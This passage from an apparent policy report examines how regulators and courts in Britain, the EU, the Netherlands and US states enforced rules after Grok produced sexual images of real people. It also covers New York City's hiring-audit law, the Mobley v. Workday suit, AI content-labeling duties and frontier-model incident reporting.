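| Indonesia blocks Grok | January 10 | 12 |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | January 12 | 14 |
| X announces a bar on undressing real people | January 14 | 16 |
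| European Commission opens its case | January 26 | 28 |
| Dutch court orders xAI to stop | March 26 | 87 |
| Virginia and Oregon sue | November 23 | 329 |
| EU ban applies | December 2 | 338 |

The company took eleven days to make its first change, and no regulator had yet opened a formal case over the images. A day later, a government issued the first binding order, which cut off access. The Commission had already ordered X on January 8 to keep its documents about Grok, but that order did not protect the people in the pictures.

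The first European court order against Grok came from a private lawsuit. Offlimits, which helps victims of online abuse, used a Dutch procedure for urgent claims, in which a judge can give a provisional ruling within weeks. Just before the hearing, it showed that Grok could still make a sexual video of a real person. The judge ordered xAI to stop generating sexual material of people in the Netherlands without their consent.

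Ofcom, by contrast, has to gather evidence, issue a provisional notice, hear the company's reply and then decide. By October 14, 275 days after opening the case, it had not issued the provisional notice, though it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. Ofcom says a decision needs these steps to survive an appeal, and X does appeal decisions. Even so, the delay means that a regulator's decision can punish what happened in January but comes too late to limit it.

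### Questions that several enforcers asked

| Question | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did X assess the risk of adding Grok's image tools? | Ofcom | Commission, Irish regulator | None |
| Did the companies have a lawful basis for using people's photographs? | ICO | Irish regulator | None |
| Were there adequate safeguards against making or showing the images? | Ofcom (on X), ICO | Commission, Irish regulator | Virginia, Oregon, victims |
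| Did X remove illegal images quickly? | Ofcom | Mainly the Commission | None |
| Did the companies mislead customers about safety? | None | None | Virginia, Oregon |
| Did anyone at the companies commit a crime? | None | Paris prosecutors | None |

Enforcers are asking four of the six questions in at least two places each. Enforcers within the same territory overlap much less, on one question in Britain and two in the EU. The Commission and the Irish regulator could both impose fines over the same images, but the later fine would have to satisfy the EU rule against double punishment.

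The British and Irish privacy inquiries overlap almost entirely, but they protect different people. Before Britain left the EU's data protection system, the Irish regulator would probably have led for British users of X as well. X now has to explain the same design decisions twice. This is wasteful, though some of the extra work is only sending the same documents to a second regulator. British users gain a regulator that is also investigating xAI, which the Irish inquiry does not cover.

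### What each regime can take credit for

The January restrictions can't be attributed to any single regime. Before January 9, Ofcom and the ICO had asked questions, the Commission had demanded that X keep its records, India's government had ordered a review, and the press was reporting new victims daily. Before January 14, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a case, and California was about to announce its own. X was responding to two weeks of publicity and pressure from all these sources at once.

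In its second restriction, X promised to block the images where they were illegal. A company acting only out of embarrassment would have had little reason to distinguish between countries, so national laws probably decided who was protected, whichever enforcer was asking. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December over other duties, but the fine had not made the company cautious about releasing Grok's tools.

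Ofcom can take full credit for one change. Its staff found that some accounts could open pornography on X without proving their age. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised this, and Ofcom dropped that part of its case without making a finding. But Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation.

X also promised in May to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster, and met its first targets. The legal news service MLex reported that this commitment was separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). In October, Ofcom's chair told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that X "has changed". His claim was well supported on these matters, but nobody has published evidence that it also applies to Grok's images.

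The Dutch order is the clearest example of a regime that worked because it was independent of the others. Offlimits produced its own evidence and needed no finding from Ofcom or the Commission. The order protects only people in the Netherlands.

### Whether anyone waited

The European regulators do not appear to be leaving the work to one another. The ICO contacted both companies on January 7, two days after Ofcom, and the two regulators published their plans on the same day in February. Both promised to coordinate. Ireland's online-safety regulator did not open a competing case, but it had little choice, because the Digital Services Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the risk duties of very large platforms.

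Early action against Grok also fits Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons, since Grok was a famous product with a named owner. Fewer people saw the stand-alone app's pictures, so the harm was closer to the kind that the theory predicts regulators will neglect, and fewer authorities pursued the app.

American states are the most likely exception. All 35 signatories of the January letter had the same facts, and each had a consumer protection law. Kelley Drye observed at the time that most had announced no investigation. By late November only Virginia and Oregon had sued, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, called theirs the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. The other 33 may be investigating privately, may have thought the January restrictions were enough, or may be leaving the expense to Virginia and Oregon. If more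 of them file now that they can copy those two complaints, cost was probably the main reason for the delay.

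## Disclosure duties and whether other enforcers can use them

If cost explains why 33 of the 35 attorneys general have not sued over Grok, more of them would probably sue if someone else gathered the evidence. Disclosure duties can supply that evidence by making a company put on record facts that an enforcer would otherwise have to find. They work only if the duty falls on whoever knows the facts, someone checks the statements, and a party with legal power can act on them. In the New Hampshire robocall case, nobody checked the customer's assurance behind Lingo's A grades. New York City's law on hiring software has been in force long enough to show what happens at each of these steps.

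### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

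The auditor compares how often the tool favors people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

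Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, although discrimination law still applies. DCWP sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP also states that the vendor that created a tool is not responsible for the audit.

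The duty therefore falls on a party that often does not know the facts. Most employers lease these tools. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and model (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. The rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

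In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

An employer with no posted audit had not necessarily broken the law. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might be hiding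 a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It lets researchers count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably withheld audits on purpose. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a class of rejected applicants win much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said many tools on the market would fall below that threshold.

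Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because no public repository exists. Some employers had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

Published audits can also hide bias when applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and the audit leaves out 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and only 10 advanced, the true rate for women would be 55 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. The missing group is usually more mixed than that, but when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools that had passed could fail.

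### What the city did with the audits

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026). To see why, the auditors called the city's 311 help line, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their test calls about such tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

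DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help but mostly did not. Its commissioner at the time had already explained part of the difficulty to the City Council, saying that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

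The 32 companies were also the wrong sample for finding the worst offenders, because DCWP took them from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Every company it checked had at least tried to comply, and the review would have missed an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, report that the agency declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all 17 of the comptroller's findings. Those refusals matter more than the accepted recommendations, because better complaint handling won't help much when applicants can't tell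 that software rejected them.

The agency may have changed its position since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Whether DCWP uses this added capacity against employers who publish nothing will show how much of the earlier failure came from a lack of resources.

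Newer state laws still put the disclosure duty on the employer. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) summarizes two of them. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so. Connecticut will require a notice from October 2027 that includes the tool's trade name, so a rejected applicant would at least know which vendor to look into.

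### The discrimination suit that reached the vendor

Derek Mobley's claim against Workday, an AI hiring vendor, proceeded without the help of a disclosure law. Judge Rita Lin allowed it in 2024 because employers had plausibly made Workday their agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that they had done so by handing it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, and dismissed a claim that it had aided and abetted discrimination (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

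In May 2025 Lin let applicants join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to go ahead, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from California.

On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the larger classes that the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's reasons. Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, since each employer chooses which features to turn on and whom to reject. It also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that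 its AI scored them. It argues that applicants to the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature reported the same outcomes as applicants to nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

A working disclosure law could help resolve the argument about missing evidence. If every employer had told applicants that it was using a named Workday feature, the plaintiffs could prove who had been through it. New York's notices do less, because DCWP's list of required contents does not include the tool's name, though DCWP asks people who complain to supply it. The city's audits would not help this collective much either, since they cover sex and race but not age, and Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages.

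Private testing has not made up for the lack of disclosure. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A vendor that tests through its lawyers can therefore learn about a problem without creating evidence for plaintiffs. A statute requiring vendors to publish test results would change that, but Local Law 144 has no such requirement.

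The suit also matters because federal enforcers are less likely to bring one like it. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that harm one group more than another and don't require proof of intent. Burrows, who once chaired the federal agency for employment discrimination, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate-impact protection is among the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. New York's audits report impact ratios, which are evidence of disparate impact, but the federal agency best placed to use them has been told not to prioritize such cases.

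### Labels on AI-made images, audio and video

A label on an AI-made picture depends on several firms. The creator has to put a mark in the file, the mark has to survive copying and editing, and the platform has to read it and show it to viewers. The EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, cover different parts of this process.

| Law | Party | Duty | Starting date |
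|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers | Disclose that content is a deepfake | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Creators | Mark output so that machines can detect it as AI-made | December 2, 2026 |
| California | Creators with over a million monthly users | Embed a hidden mark, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Detect standard marks, show users what they reveal, and not knowingly strip them | January 1, 2027 |
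| California | Makers of cameras, phones and similar devices | Let users embed a mark showing that a device captured the content | January 1, 2028, for new devices |

The EU's marking duty applies only to the creator. The AI Act does not require social networks to display the mark, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against the risks they find. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun does not have to disclose it either. California's amendment closes part of this gap by placing duties on distributors.

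Tests of what platforms did voluntarily make it fairly clear that they need to be compelled to disclose AI content. In 2025 Indicator, the publication that counted nudify sites, published a test in which it posted 516 AI-made items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. About 30% received a correct label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded one video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The *Post*'s test was very small, and both tests came before the legal duties began, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether the new laws work.

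Viewers also see a label only if every step works, unlike in the detection models, where enforcers act independently. If creators mark 90% of AI-made images, 60% of those marks survive, and platforms display half of the surviving marks, viewers see a label on 27% of AI-made images. Adding another firm that has to pass on the mark would lower the figure.

Labels will probably be missing more often from deceptive content, because someone who wants to deceive can use a freely available model that adds no mark, or take a screenshot that removes it. Viewers who get used to labels may then trust unlabeled fakes more. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

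The hidden mark is more useful to other enforcers than the visible label. California requires the mark to include the creator's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier, where technically feasible. An investigator with a fake recording could learn which company's records to demand, though the mark does not name the user. The EU's rule requires only that machines can detect that the content is artificial. In California, the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, but a person depicted in an unmarked fake cannot sue under the Act.

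### Incident reports from frontier developers

Three sets of rules now require developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, to report serious incidents to governments. The rules cover mostly the same few companies, and none of the three sets makes the reports public.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
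| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

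If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and lets the developer notify any appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Meta has refused to sign the code, so only the vaguer statutory wording applies to it.

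These duties overlap less than they appear to in the table, because the laws define an incident differently. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the developer should report it within five days under the EU code, even if nobody has been harmed yet. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so its emergency office might not be told before anyone is hurt, when the state could do most to help.

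Governments could fix this by sharing reports, but the rules limit how they can do so. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first consider trade secrets and security. In New York, one department receives the reports and the attorney general brings the cases, so enforcement depends on the two sharing information. EU authorities may exchange confidential information with each other, but may share it with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. If a company sent the same report to all three jurisdictions, they would not need to share it with each other, and the company would probably spend less on lawyers.

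California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies its state duty. Congress has not enacted such a rule, and the FRONTIER Act would instead restrict the states' own reporting duties.

Private plaintiffs get the least from these reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. A detailed account of how someone stole a model could help the next thief, which is a good reason for secrecy. But an injured person may never learn that the developer reported the incident, and would have to ask for the report in a lawsuit.

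### Whether disclosure works slowly

Defenders of disclosure can reply that two or three years is too short a trial, because journalists, plaintiffs and regulators may use a published audit later even if it changes nothing at first. For example, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made American lenders report where they made home loans. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used the data to show that Atlanta's lenders made about five times as many loans in white neighborhoods as in black ones with similar incomes. The Justice Department then investigated, and in 1992 Decatur Federal, a local lender, agreed to pay $1 million to 48 black applicants whom it had turned down.

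That took 17 years, and the published figures did not prove discrimination against anyone, but investigators used them to choose which lenders' files to open. This was possible because all covered lenders had to report in a form that let outsiders compare them. In New York, hiring audits come only from employers who decide that the law applies to them, in whatever format they choose, so a newspaper could not use the audits to compare the city's employers.

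Disclosure can work faster when a false statement is itself an offence and a regulator already supervises the company. In its 2019 case over what Facebook had told investors about misuse of data, the SEC had to decide only whether the company's statement was true, not whether users had suffered.

Local Law 144 has produced a small success of this kind. The comptroller's staff found their 17 potential violations in audits that employers had published and outsiders had collected, so the evidence reached a public body within about two years. The evidence went no further because DCWP would not commit to investigating all 17, and the law gives applicants no right to sue over a missing or defective audit.

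Making disclosures more useful to plaintiffs also gives companies more reason to withhold them. To counter that, New York could require employers to file every audit with DCWP, and require any employer that claims its software is exempt to file a signed statement saying so. Failing to file would then be a breach that DCWP could prove from its own records, and others could use a false exemption claim as evidence. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk companies take by disclosing, as Connecticut does in part by letting courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.
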